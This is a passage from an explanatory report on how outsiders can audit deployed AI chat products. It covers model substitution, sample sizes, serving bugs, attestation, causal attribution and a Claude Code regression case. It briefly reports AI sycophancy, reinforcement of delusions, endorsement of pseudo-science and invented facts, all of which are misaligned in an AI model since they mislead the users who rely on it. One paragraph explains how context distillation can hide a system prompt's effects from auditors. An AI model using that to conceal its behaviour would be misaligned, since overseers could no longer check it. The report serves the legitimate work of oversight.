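At a tie, this probability is 50%. If a small change to the weights moves $\Delta$ from 0 to 0.05, the probability at a temperature of 1 rises to 51.2%, a change that would take thousands of requests to detect. At a temperature of 0.01 it rises to 99.3%, and a handful of requests would be enough.

Such ties are common. The researchers send very short prompts three times each and keep those whose first output token varies. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days, and 8 changed. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes. On January 29, the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different model with about twice as many parameters.

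This method needs a temperature close to zero, which the newest version of Anthropic's API no longer lets customers set. It also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the researchers couldn't see the first token. Like the other tests, it was built for APIs. In a chat app, routing, memory and A/B tests already give two people different systems, so a tester would have to rule those out first.

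#### Naming the substitute

Fingerprinting is an attempt to identify which known model produced a set of answers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used it on "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 in places where the developer doesn't sell them. They found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers. Of 24 endpoints from three of the services, 11 failed the fingerprint check. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers.

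Zhang and colleagues treat a low score as evidence that the endpoint doesn't reproduce the official one. They speak of substitution only when the fingerprint matches a specific other model, and they regard even that match as evidence rather than proof because the method is probabilistic.

### How many prompts it takes to see a failure become more common

An auditor may care less about whether the text has changed than about whether a particular failure has become more common. Suppose a chat product gives a dangerous answer to 2% of questions about combining medicines, and the auditor wants to know if an update raises this to 4%. A standard approximation for the number of prompts needed before the update, and again after it, is

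$$n = \frac{7.84\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two failure rates. The 7.84 is $(1.96 + 0.84)^2$. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm and the 0.84 to 80% power. With these rates,

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.0196 + 0.0384)}{0.0004} \approx 1{,}140$$

The auditor should then see about 23 dangerous answers before the update and 46 after it. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% would take about 3,820 prompts per period.

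To detect a doubling of a small failure rate $p$, $n$ must be roughly $23.5/p$, so a failure that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many prompts.

Testing for many failures at once also raises the number. An auditor who checks 20 unrelated behaviours at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing has changed. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, and each test then needs more data to keep its power. The table gives the prompts needed per period for each behaviour:

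| Failure rate doubles | One test | 20 tests | 100 tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From 2% to 4% | 1,140 | 2,170 | 2,710 |
| From 0.2% to 0.4% | 11,700 | 22,300 | 27,900 |
| From 0.02% to 0.04% | 117,600 | 224,000 | 280,000 |

Rarity matters much more than the number of tests. Repeated checks also count as multiple tests, so someone who runs one comparison a day at the 5% level should expect about 18 false alarms a year from a system that never changes.

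The formula assumes that the prompts are drawn independently from the questions the auditor cares about. Asking one question 1,140 times measures the failure rate for that question only. The formula also assumes that somebody can grade every answer correctly, and grading medical advice may cost more than the API calls.

### Three bugs that changed Claude's answers

The model's answers can also get worse when its weights stay the same. In August 2025 users began to complain about Claude, and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced the problems to three bugs in the software and hardware settings used to serve the model.

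The first began on August 5, when Anthropic's software started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected about 0.8% of the model's requests until August 29, when a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers made it worse. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of the model's requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The routing was "sticky", so a user who had reached a wrong server was likely to be sent back to it for follow-up messages, while other users noticed nothing.

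The second bug began on August 25 with a faulty setting on some of Anthropic's Google-designed chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word.

The third bug was in the compiler, the software that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for those chips. To save time, the system used an approximate search for the most likely next tokens. The bug sometimes made this search return completely wrong results, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the problem until late August, when Anthropic removed it because its engineers believed they had fixed the root cause.

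Anthropic's evaluations missed the bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic rolled back or fixed the bugs on its own platform in the first half of September. On September 12 it announced in *Model output quality* (2025), a running notice on its status page, that it had identified the root causes. It published the full explanation on September 17, 43 days after the first bug appeared.

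An outside monitor would have struggled to detect the misrouting in its early stage, when it affected 0.8% of requests. A tester who sent 200 independent requests would have had a 20% chance of never reaching a wrong server. Even if every misrouted request had produced a failure, a 2% failure rate would have risen only to about 2.8%, and detecting that increase takes roughly 6,000 prompts per period. Sticky routing makes a single test account even less informative, because its requests aren't independent. A tester who used Claude through Amazon's cloud would have encountered misrouting less often, since it peaked there at 0.18%.

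### When the tested version is not the served version

Published scores can come from a version that the public never gets. Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard on which visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a few developers could privately test several variants there and withdraw scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4.

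Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if nobody cheats. If 27 equally good variants differed in score only because of chance variation in the votes, the top one would on average score about two standard errors above its true level. The study also estimates that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data. In its experiments, training on even limited amounts of such data raised performance on a related test by up to 112% in relative terms, so a high rank may partly reflect training on Arena-style questions.

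Meta advertised an Arena score for Llama 4 Maverick that came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, but the weights it released were different. The Arena's operators said in April 2025 that Meta should have made this clearer. They disputed *The Leaderboard Illusion*, however, replying that every developer was welcome to submit more models, so it was not unfair for one to run more tests than others. Armand Joulin, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that Google had submitted only one version of its Gemma 3 model before release. None of these replies lets a user check whether the model that earned the score is the one now answering.

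### How a developer could prove which model ran

The simplest step is for the developer to publish a hash of the model's weights. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing a single number in the file produces a completely different string. The hash doesn't reveal the weights. An evaluator could compare the hash of the model it tested with the hash the developer states for the model it serves. But the developer could state one model's hash and run another model, so the hash has to be tied to the computer that produced the answer.

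Secure-hardware attestation lets a user check which software and weights are loaded into a protected area of the chip, called a trusted execution environment. The hardware calculates hashes of the software and weights and signs them with a key that the manufacturer built in. The user checks the signature and compares the hashes with the published ones. This requires trusting the chip's manufacturer instead of the AI company's word.

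The protection seems to slow a model only modestly. Cai and colleagues ran a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on one Nvidia H100 chip in 2025, with and without the protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protected version produced about 3% fewer tokens per second and took 16% longer to begin each answer. With a single request, it was 15% slower overall. Cai and colleagues see adoption by providers as the main barrier.

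Scale may be another obstacle to attestation. Anthropic spreads each Claude model over tens of chips or more, and it serves Claude on three kinds of hardware, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google. A test on one H100 is weak evidence of how much overhead attestation would add across that whole system. Attestation also wouldn't have identified the September 2025 bugs as bugs. The hash of the weights would have been correct throughout, and a changed hash for the serving software would have shown only that Anthropic had updated it. A hash of the weights would likewise miss changes to the system prompt, the router and the filters.

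With zero-knowledge proofs, the provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to its weights, then proves mathematically that those weights gave a particular output for a particular input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting the hardware. But the proofs are slow to compute. In 2022 one such system needed 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image-recognition network, as Gao and colleagues note. By 2024 a system called zkLLM could handle a language model with 13 billion parameters, but each proof still took several minutes and was about 200 kilobytes, according to Chauvin and colleagues. That might be tolerable for spot checks on a small model, but it is far too slow for every message in a chat product, whose model is presumably much larger.

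Checks that rerun some of the model's work take less computation. With TOPLOC, a method from 2025, the provider attaches a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activations to its answer. A checker who has the same weights runs the text through them and checks whether the fingerprint matches, allowing for small rounding differences. Token-DiFR, also from 2025, compares the answer's tokens with those a trusted copy produces from the same random seed. Both work well for a public model. For a closed one, the developer would have to give the weights to an outside checker or let the checker run them on the developer's machines.

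## Can outside tests show which part caused a failure?

An outsider who proves that a chat product has changed still has to find out which part changed. Asking the product questions often isn't enough, because different combinations of components can produce the same answers. Statisticians call this an identification problem. If two explanations predict exactly the same data, collecting more of that data won't show which is correct.

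Suppose a product starts leaving warnings out of its answers about medicines. The company may have added "keep answers short" to the system prompt, or it may have left the prompt alone and retrained the model to be brief. Write $M_1$ for the original model, $s_1$ for the prompt with the new line, $M_2$ for the retrained model and $s_0$ for the prompt without the line. If

$$M_1(s_1, m, r, h, u) = M_2(s_0, m, r, h, u)$$

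for every message $u$, meaning that every possible answer has the same probability on both sides, then ten million test questions tell the auditor no more about the cause than ten would.

### Training a prompt into the weights

Developers can achieve this equality, at least approximately, with context distillation, which trains a model to give the same answers without some text in its input as it would have given with that text. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) traces the idea back to 2021.

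The same model serves as both "teacher" and "student", as *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) explains, but only the teacher sees the prompt. In the version that *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes, the student answers a question without the prompt. Training then compares the student's probabilities for each token with the teacher's, and adjusts the student's weights to bring the two closer:

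$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(M_\theta(\cdot \mid u, y_{<t}) \,\|\, M(\cdot \mid c, u, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, and $\theta$ is the student's weights. KL measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero only when they are identical.

The prompt $c$ can be a system prompt. *When Context Returns* (2026) distilled system prompts into several models. Its comparison without a prompt kept the markers around the system prompt but deleted the text between them. A model trained this way follows an instruction that no longer appears in its input, so an auditor who managed to read the product's system prompt would find nothing wrong with it.

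Real distillation is imperfect, so the student will probably differ from the teacher on unusual messages. A two-sample test might therefore show that the prompted and distilled systems differ. But the auditor would need a labelled sample from at least one of them to know which was which, and normally only the company could provide that.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) distinguishes failures that no available signal could reveal from failures that an added monitor would catch. A similar distinction seems to apply to tracing a failure to a component. If a model has been trained to reproduce a prompt's effects perfectly, asking more questions will never show whether the behavior comes from the prompt or the model, but an auditor who can switch a component off gets a new kind of evidence.

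### The switches an outsider has

Users of chat products do control a few components, though rarely one at a time:

| Control | What it changes | What can spoil the comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory off | $m$ | ChatGPT can still use limited context in rare, high-risk situations |
| Search off | $r$ | Some products have no such switch |
| Fresh account | $m$, $h$ and any risk rating | The new account may land in a different A/B test |
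| API in place of the app | $s$, $m$, $r$, routing, filters and perhaps $M$ | Too much changes at once |
| Pinned snapshot | $M$ | The app may never have run that snapshot |
| Reasoning effort | A setting of $M$ | In ChatGPT, a different level can also mean a different model |

A factorial design tests every combination of switch settings. Two switches give four combinations and six give 64. The auditor sends the same prompts to all of them, in random order and over the same days, so that an unannounced update affects every combination about equally. Every answer provides information about every switch, so the design is less wasteful than it sounds. It can also reveal interactions between switches, which an auditor can easily miss by flipping one switch, checking whether the failure goes away, and flipping it back before trying the next.

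### A failure with two causes

Suppose a company replaces its old model and also turns on memory for its users. An auditor measures how often the product gives a dangerous answer about medicines in all four combinations:

| | Memory off | Memory on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old model | 2% | 3% |
| New model | 3% | 9% |

Together the two changes raise the failure rate by 7 points, from 2% to 9%. Switching memory off again cuts it from 9% to 3%, or 6 points. Going back to the old model also cuts it by 6 points. The two cuts add up to 12 points, well over the total rise, because most of the harm appears only when both changes are present. Each change alone adds 1 point, so if they acted separately the combined failure rate would be 4%. The other 5 points are the interaction:

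$$9 - 3 - 3 + 2 = 5$$

(OpenAI suspected a combination of this kind in the GPT-4o update of April 2025, but published no such table.)

One way to divide the 7 points is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a joint gain among partners. It introduces the changes in every possible order and averages what each one adds. The new model adds 1 point if it comes first (from 2% to 3%) and 6 if it comes second (from 3% to 9%), so its share is

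$$\frac{1 + 6}{2} = 3.5$$

Memory also gets 3.5, and the shares sum to 7. With two changes, the Shapley value always splits their interaction equally. A share of 3.5 doesn't mean that either change alone would cause 3.5 points of damage, and in this example neither would.

Suppose the company has retired the old model, so the auditor can test only the bottom row of the table. The auditor switches memory off, correctly measures a fall in failures from 9% to 3%, and blames memory. An engineer inside the company, who can bring back the old model for users with memory on, correctly measures the same fall in the right-hand column and blames the model.

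What counts as the cause therefore depends on the comparison. The new model added 1 point of risk for people who never used memory and 6 points for people who had it on all along. Someone judging whether the company should have launched the model would want both numbers, weighted by how many users had memory on, while someone trying to stop the failures quickly only needs to know that removing either change prevents most of them. If auditors write that "memory caused the failure" without naming their baseline, readers can't tell which of these questions they are answering.

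To see the interaction, the auditor would have had to test the old model, with memory on and off, before it disappeared. Interactions also take more data. Detecting the fall from 9% to 3% with 80% power takes about 240 prompts in each of two combinations. For the 5-point interaction, the variances of all four cells count:

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.0196 + 0.0291 + 0.0291 + 0.0819)}{0.05^2} \approx 500$$

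That is 500 prompts in each of four combinations, or 2,000 in all.

Interactions can also be negligible. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two design choices in a program that searches logs for errors. The program's accuracy was 69.63% with neither choice, 72.69% with one, 86.73% with the other and 90.41% with both. The interaction is only 0.62 percentage points, so each choice gets nearly the same credit whether it is added alone or on top of the other. An auditor can't know in advance whether interactions will matter in a given failure.

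### Comparing the API with the app

The API is perhaps the most tempting control in the table because it removes much of the product layer in one step. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) made the most careful comparison so far in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. Between March and May 2026, they sent identical questions to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through both the chat websites and the APIs.

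The researchers switched off memory and, where possible, web search. Gemini had no switch for web search, so they added an instruction not to search to every prompt, which itself changed the input. They sent each question five times, always in a fresh browser and a new chat, and submitted it to the app and the API within seconds of each other.

The APIs scored 3.4 percentage points higher than the apps on average across nine benchmarks. The difference was statistically significant in 42 of the 63 system-benchmark pairs, mostly in the API's favour. The gap was largest on a sycophancy test, which presents a personal dispute and then a version with the moral roles reversed, and checks whether the model sides with the person asking both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided this 72.6% of the time through the API but 44.2% of the time in the app. The ranking of two models also reversed on a common-sense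 reasoning test, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the smaller Haiku by 5 points through the API but narrowly lost to it in the app.

Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the app by adding publicly circulated copies of the companies' system prompts. This made repeated answers about as inconsistent as the app's, but the average size of the accuracy gap barely changed, from 6.5 points to 6.4. (These figures ignore the direction of each gap and cover only the five systems with available prompts, so they are larger than 3.4.) They also tried different sampling settings on four models and two benchmarks, and none of the eight tests showed a significant effect on accuracy. Changing the reasoning budget had an effect in one of eight tests.

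These results make it less likely that the prompt, the sampling settings or the reasoning budget alone explains the gap, but they don't rule any of them out. The circulated prompts may have been incomplete or out of date. Because the researchers varied one setting at a time, they could have missed an interaction, such as one between the real prompt and a low reasoning budget. They also couldn't confirm that the app and the API ran the same weights. The researchers conclude that outsiders who cannot intervene on particular layers can't tell a new model from revised instructions, another changed component or an interaction.

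*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested two models, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, each through both the app and the API. In each of the four combinations, another AI model played a user drawn to conspiracy theories, mania or pseudo-science in 14 conversations of 20 turns. Research assistants scored every reply for harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful behaviour, such as referring the user to outside help.

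ChatGPT-4o behaved harmfully almost twice as much through the API as in the app, while ChatGPT-5 was slightly worse in the app. The effect of the app therefore depends on the model. The exact sizes of these differences are uncertain because each combination of model and interface had only 14 conversations and the graders agreed only moderately, but the difference for ChatGPT-4o is large.

The same study shows that running the tests at different times can easily distort such a comparison. In August 2025, an earlier run of the same 14 scenarios, through the same API name for ChatGPT-5, found about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour. By October, that ratio had roughly reversed. Someone who had tested the API in August and the app in October would have credited the app with an improvement that had also happened in the API.

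Other comparisons of API and web versions also find differences in both directions. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how far chatbots endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim. GPT-4.1 endorsed it more through the API (34.7 against 12.6 on the web), and Gemini 3 Pro more on the web (35.7 against 15.0). Grok 4.1 Fast scored about the same on both in November 2025, but in the next round it consistently scored 75 through the API and averaged 5.5 on the web. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) found that answers to personality questionnaires were less hostile through the API than through the chat interface, although one might expect the consumer product to have stronger restrictions.

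A component available in both the app and the API can differ between them. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) compared the websites that ChatGPT used for product recommendations and found that the app and the API had no website in common for 60.9% of questions. The app relied mostly on reviews and editorial sites, while the API used manufacturers' sites much more.

The API can still help narrow down the cause. If a failure also appears through the API, with no custom instructions, memory or search, then the app's versions of those components are not necessary for it, and the model itself is the most likely cause. If the failure disappears, at least one of the many differences between the app and the API matters, and those may include different model weights. Narrowing it down further requires testing in the app, which is slow. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three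 hours to avoid burdening the companies and triggering bot detection. At that pace, the 2,000 prompts in the memory example would take 40 hours.

### Finding the faulty step in a complete log

Better records would help, but research on multi-agent systems suggests that they would not make it easy to trace a failure to its cause. In these systems, several AI agents work together on a task, each with a different role, such as planning, browsing the web or writing code. The log records what each agent wrote at each step. When the task fails, a developer wants to know which agent made the decisive mistake and at which step.

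*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for this problem, Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total marking the agent and step responsible in each run, and were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The benchmark defines the decisive error in a run as the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

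The researchers then asked language models to find the mistake in each log. They tried showing a model the whole log at once, showing it one step at a time, and repeatedly asking it which half contained the mistake. The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, but no method found the exact step in more than 14.2% of runs.

Results from 2026 are better but vary widely:

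| Study | Failures tested | Method | Exact step found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues (2025) | Who&When, all logs | Best prompting method | 14.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Who&When, short logs | GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Who&When, long logs | Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.3% |
| Chen and colleagues (2026) | TraceElephant, full records | AI agent that searches the log | 30.3% |
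| Chen and colleagues (2026) | TraceElephant, full records | The same, with reruns | 33.3% |
| Duan and colleagues | TraceElephant | Trained program | 27.1% |
| Duan and colleagues | Who&When Pro, planted errors | Trained program | 90.9% |

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest scores on Who&When. The short logs average 9 steps and the long ones 29. Judging by the percentages, the test used only 28 long logs, so Opus 4.8 beat the newer Opus 5, which scored 35.7%, by a single log. Newer models may well do better. *DeFA* (2026) reports that the step-by-step method, run with three different models, found the exact step in 22% to 27% of Who&When runs but came within three steps in about 60%.

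Zheng and colleagues also examined the activations of seven small open models. A simple classifier trained on Qwen 7B's activations identified the faulty step in 47.6% of the short logs, while the model's best answers identified it in 14.3%. So part of the difficulty may be getting information that is already in a model's activations into its answers.

Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote, but not the instructions, history and other context it received first. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that at least 21% of the failures could not be reliably attributed from such logs. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, includes the agents' inputs for 220 failures. When they hid the inputs and the description of the system, accuracy in identifying the exact step that caused the failure fell from about 30% to 17%. Ordinary chat transcripts leave out the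 same kind of context.

The two benchmarks also define a cause differently, so they can trace the same failure to different steps in the same log. Suppose one agent invents a fact at step 3, and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, misses it at step 5. Who&When identifies step 3 as the cause, because correcting it would have made the run succeed. In TraceElephant, the cause is step 5, because the system could still have recovered until then.

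People also find it harder to locate the error in long runs. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators marked the critical error in each failed run. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.91 for customer-service tasks averaging 29 steps and 0.67 for coding tasks averaging 120. In the 1,140 failures of *LongRCA Bench* (2026), the original mistake came a median of 48 steps before the end, so there are many later steps where a symptom could be mistaken for the cause.

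The 90.9% in the table comes from Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When that consists of artificial failures. *ReCast* (2026) says that Who&When Pro's creators planted one error in each of a set of successful runs and kept the runs that then failed. This gives a firm answer about the cause, which human labels can't. But when Duan and colleagues trained their program on such runs, it still found 86.8% of the planted errors with the content words masked and the task description removed. That suggests it may partly recognise the style of a planted error. On types of agent system absent from its training data, it was right 49.0% of the time, slightly below the 49.4% that always guessing the last step would have scored. The same method found the cause of only 27.1% of the natural failures in TraceElephant, although it also had far fewer examples to learn from there.

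All of these methods except the reruns infer the cause from reading logs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished log can't separate what caused a failure from what merely happened alongside it. They propose restoring the system to a point before the failure, changing only the suspected part of what the agent sees, and letting the agent continue.

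Restoring a system accurately is difficult, and developers can miss errors if they only compare restored copies with one another. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random and a fixed script took the place of an AI model. Copies restored from the same snapshot agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Restoring that position made the copies match the original run in all 24 states.

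An exact replay may be impossible for models that run on a company's servers. The alternative is to run the original and altered versions many times each and compare their failure rates, but outsiders can do this only for components that the product lets users change.

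## What happened when customers diagnosed Claude Code from outside?

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, gives outsiders more evidence than a chat website does. It runs on the customer's computer, where it reads files, edits code and runs commands, and it sends requests to a Claude model on Anthropic's servers. It also saves a record of every session to the customer's disk. In April 2026 two customers used these records to argue that the product had got worse and to explain why. Three weeks later Anthropic published its own explanation.

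### Who wrote the complaint

On April 2 the GitHub account stellaraccident filed an issue (a public bug report) against Claude Code. According to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*, a LinkedIn post tied the account to Stella Laurenzo, senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD. Her collaborator Ben Vanik posted the analysis as a gist (a document shared on GitHub) titled *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026).

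Vanik wrote in the gist that it drew on his own data, and Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) names Laurenzo as the person who filed the issue and Vanik as the analyst, though press accounts often credit Laurenzo with both roles. Claude Opus 4.6, the model the complaint was about, generated the text from the logs.

### What the customers measured

The logs covered January 30 to April 1. They contained 6,852 session files, 234,760 tool calls (single actions, such as opening a file) and 17,871 thinking blocks (the reasoning a model writes before it acts).

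The first measure was the length of that reasoning. In early March the text began to disappear from the logs, but each block kept a "signature", a string of characters that was longer when the reasoning was longer. The two lengths had a correlation of 0.971 across the 7,146 blocks that had both, so Vanik's analysis used signatures to estimate the length of the missing text. The median length of the reasoning fell from about 2,200 characters at the start of February to 720 late in the month and 560 in the first days of March. After March 12, when none of the text was visible, it was about 600. The estimates assume that signature length kept the same relation to reasoning length once the text was gone, which nobody outside Anthropic could check.

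The second measure was the ratio of Claude's file reads to its file edits. The analysis also counted user interruptions and edits to files that Claude had not recently read.

| | Jan 30 – Feb 12 | Feb 13 – Mar 7 | Mar 8 – 23 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

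These changes are large, but the baseline is small. The 6.2% represents 72 edits, which implies about 1,160 edits in the first period, compared with nearly 15,000 in the last. The work had changed too. Vanik ran one to three simultaneous sessions in February and five to ten or more in early March, spread over ten projects, and monthly API requests rose from 1,498 to 119,341. He had also lost most of his logs from January, the month he remembered as good.

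The third measure came from a stop hook, a script that Claude Code runs whenever the model is about to end its turn. Vanik's script searched the model's last message for phrases such as "should I continue" and "known issue", and told it to keep working if it found one. The script fired 173 times between March 8 and 25 and, according to the gist, never before. But Vanik built it because of the trouble and added each phrase after a particular incident, so the zero may just mean that the script didn't exist yet. He could have run the same search over February's transcripts to get a real baseline, but the gist reports no such search. (The counts don't agree with one another either. The daily figures add up to 176 and the categories to 149.)

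### Did hiding the reasoning reduce it?

The gist's main claim was that hiding the reasoning text "correlates precisely" with the fall in quality. The text was missing from 1.5% of blocks on March 5, 58.4% on March 8 and all blocks from March 12. March 8 was also the day of an independent report that quality had dropped. The gist inferred that Anthropic was rationing the model's reasoning and that hiding the text concealed this.

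Its own estimates are poor evidence that hiding the text reduced reasoning, because reasoning had already shrunk by about two thirds before any text disappeared and hardly changed afterwards. Vanik could have tested this better by comparing signatures in the logs from March 7 and 8, when some blocks were hidden and others visible. If hiding went with less reasoning, the hidden blocks should have had shorter signatures than visible ones from the same day.

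The evidence that Anthropic cut reasoning at busy hours is weaker still. According to the gist, the highest hourly median was 2.6 times the lowest before March 8 and 8.8 times the lowest afterwards. But the later figure depends on an hour with only 13 blocks. Without that hour and another with 50 blocks, the ratio after March 8 is also 2.6.

### Anthropic's first answer

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on April 6 and posted the same answer on Hacker News as bcherny. He called the hiding "a UI-only change" and said it had no effect on how much the model reasoned. He suggested that Claude had mistaken missing text for missing reasoning when it analysed the logs. That criticism is only partly fair, because the signature method was an attempt to avoid this mistake.

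Cherny named two other changes. Since February 9, Opus 4.6 had used adaptive thinking by default, which lets the model decide how long to reason on each turn. In early March, Claude Code's default reasoning effort had dropped from high to medium. *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026), a commentary written the next day, called these changes unannounced, but Cherny said a dialog in the program had told users about the new effort setting.

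Laurenzo answered that no combination of effort settings had fixed the behaviour in her team's tests, according to vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. When asked, Cherny then confirmed that he knew of no other internal change that could be responsible. By then a bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning had been live for 11 days.

Cherny also read five transcripts from another user who had complained. Anthropic's telemetry showed that this user's program had sent high effort with every request, so the new default hadn't caused the problem. Cherny wrote that adaptive thinking seemed to give some turns too little reasoning. Claude had produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a software version number. He suggested switching adaptive thinking off. One user reported a huge improvement after doing so, but another got similarly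 poor results.

### The post-mortem of April 23

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* blamed three changes to the product and said that the API was unaffected.

The first was the default effort setting, which Anthropic lowered to medium on March 4 because long reasoning sometimes made the program look frozen. In its internal tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results but was much faster. Users could switch back, but most kept the default, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

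The second was the bug, which came in a change Anthropic shipped on March 26. Claude normally receives its earlier reasoning with each new message, so it can see why it made a particular edit. The change was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session that had been idle for over an hour. By then the servers had discarded their saved computation for the session and had to process the whole history again, which used up a lot of the customer's allowance in long sessions. The bug made Claude Code clear old reasoning on every later turn as well. Claude kept working but became forgetful and repetitive, and Anthropic believes the bug also drained usage limits faster. Anthropic fixed it on April 10.

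In the notation used earlier, the $h$ that reached the model was no longer the $h$ in the customer's transcript.

The third change, made on April 16, was a system prompt instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final replies. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It withdrew the instruction on April 20. Anthropic had added the instruction two weeks after Laurenzo filed her issue, so it can't explain anything she reported.

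Anthropic had trouble finding these faults even with full access. It began looking into complaints in early March but at first could not distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its employees' use reproduced the problems, and many employees were running a different build from the public one. Two unrelated experiments made the caching bug especially hard to reproduce. One of them, a change to how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic doesn't say whether this was the display change that the customers had blamed. The company took more than a week to confirm the cause of the caching bug.

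### How good was the outside diagnosis?

The customers were right that something had gone wrong. Willison concluded the same from the post-mortem, adding that the fault was in the software around the models. Laurenzo had suspected this, writing that the evidence suggested the "raw model" could still do its earlier work.

The symptoms fit lower effort well. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that effort controls how many files Claude reads, how many steps it takes before checking back with the user, and how long it reasons. Fewer reads per edit and more "should I continue?" messages are about what one would expect when effort is lowered. The timing also partly fits, since the effort change came four days before March 8. But the first reasoning text disappeared only a day after the effort change, so dates alone could hardly separate the two changes,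 and the customers seem to have blamed the wrong one.

The post-mortem doesn't explain why reads per edit fell from 6.3 in the week of February 2 to 2.8 in the week of February 16, before any of Anthropic's three changes. Adaptive thinking was introduced at about the time it could have caused the fall, and Cherny had acknowledged a problem with it, but the post-mortem never mentions adaptive thinking. The fall could also be due to sparse data and changes in the work being done. Its cause seems to be the most important point still in dispute.

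It is also unclear how much the three changes affected Laurenzo's own sessions. *The Claude Code Nerf* reports that her team had been running at maximum effort for some time. If so, the new default should not have affected them. The caching bug overlapped with only the last week of the data. Anthropic's account may therefore be correct for its customers in general but leave much of this complaint unexplained.

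The motive is also disputed. Fortune (2026) reported speculation that Anthropic was struggling to serve its new customers. Anthropic replied that it never intentionally degrades its models. Session data cannot show why Anthropic chose medium effort, so settling the dispute would take its internal records.

Different records would have settled the technical questions, and customers could already get some of them:

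| Question | Record needed | Could customers get it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the model reason less once the text was hidden? | Count of reasoning tokens in each response | No. The gist asked Anthropic to provide it |
| Did Laurenzo's sessions run at the effort she chose? | Effective effort setting for each request | Partly, by intercepting the program's traffic. Anthropic also had telemetry |
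| Did the model receive its earlier reasoning? | The full request, including any order to clear reasoning | Probably, because Claude Code sent that order itself |
| When did each change start and end? | A complete, dated change log | Partly |
| Did the length limit apply on a given day? | Dated versions of the system prompt | Yes, for anyone who had saved copies |

Anthropic publishes a dated *Changelog* for Claude Code. In *Claude Code Hidden Problem Analysis*, the customer ArkNill (2026) compared it with Anthropic's post-mortem and found no entries for the introduction or removal of the caching bug or the length limit. The changelog did include the effort change, but described it as an improvement. ArkNill also dates the return to high effort for Pro and Max subscribers to April 21, two weeks later than the post-mortem does. A log of the default effort setting by plan and version would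 resolve the disagreement.

### Would comparing the API with the product have helped?

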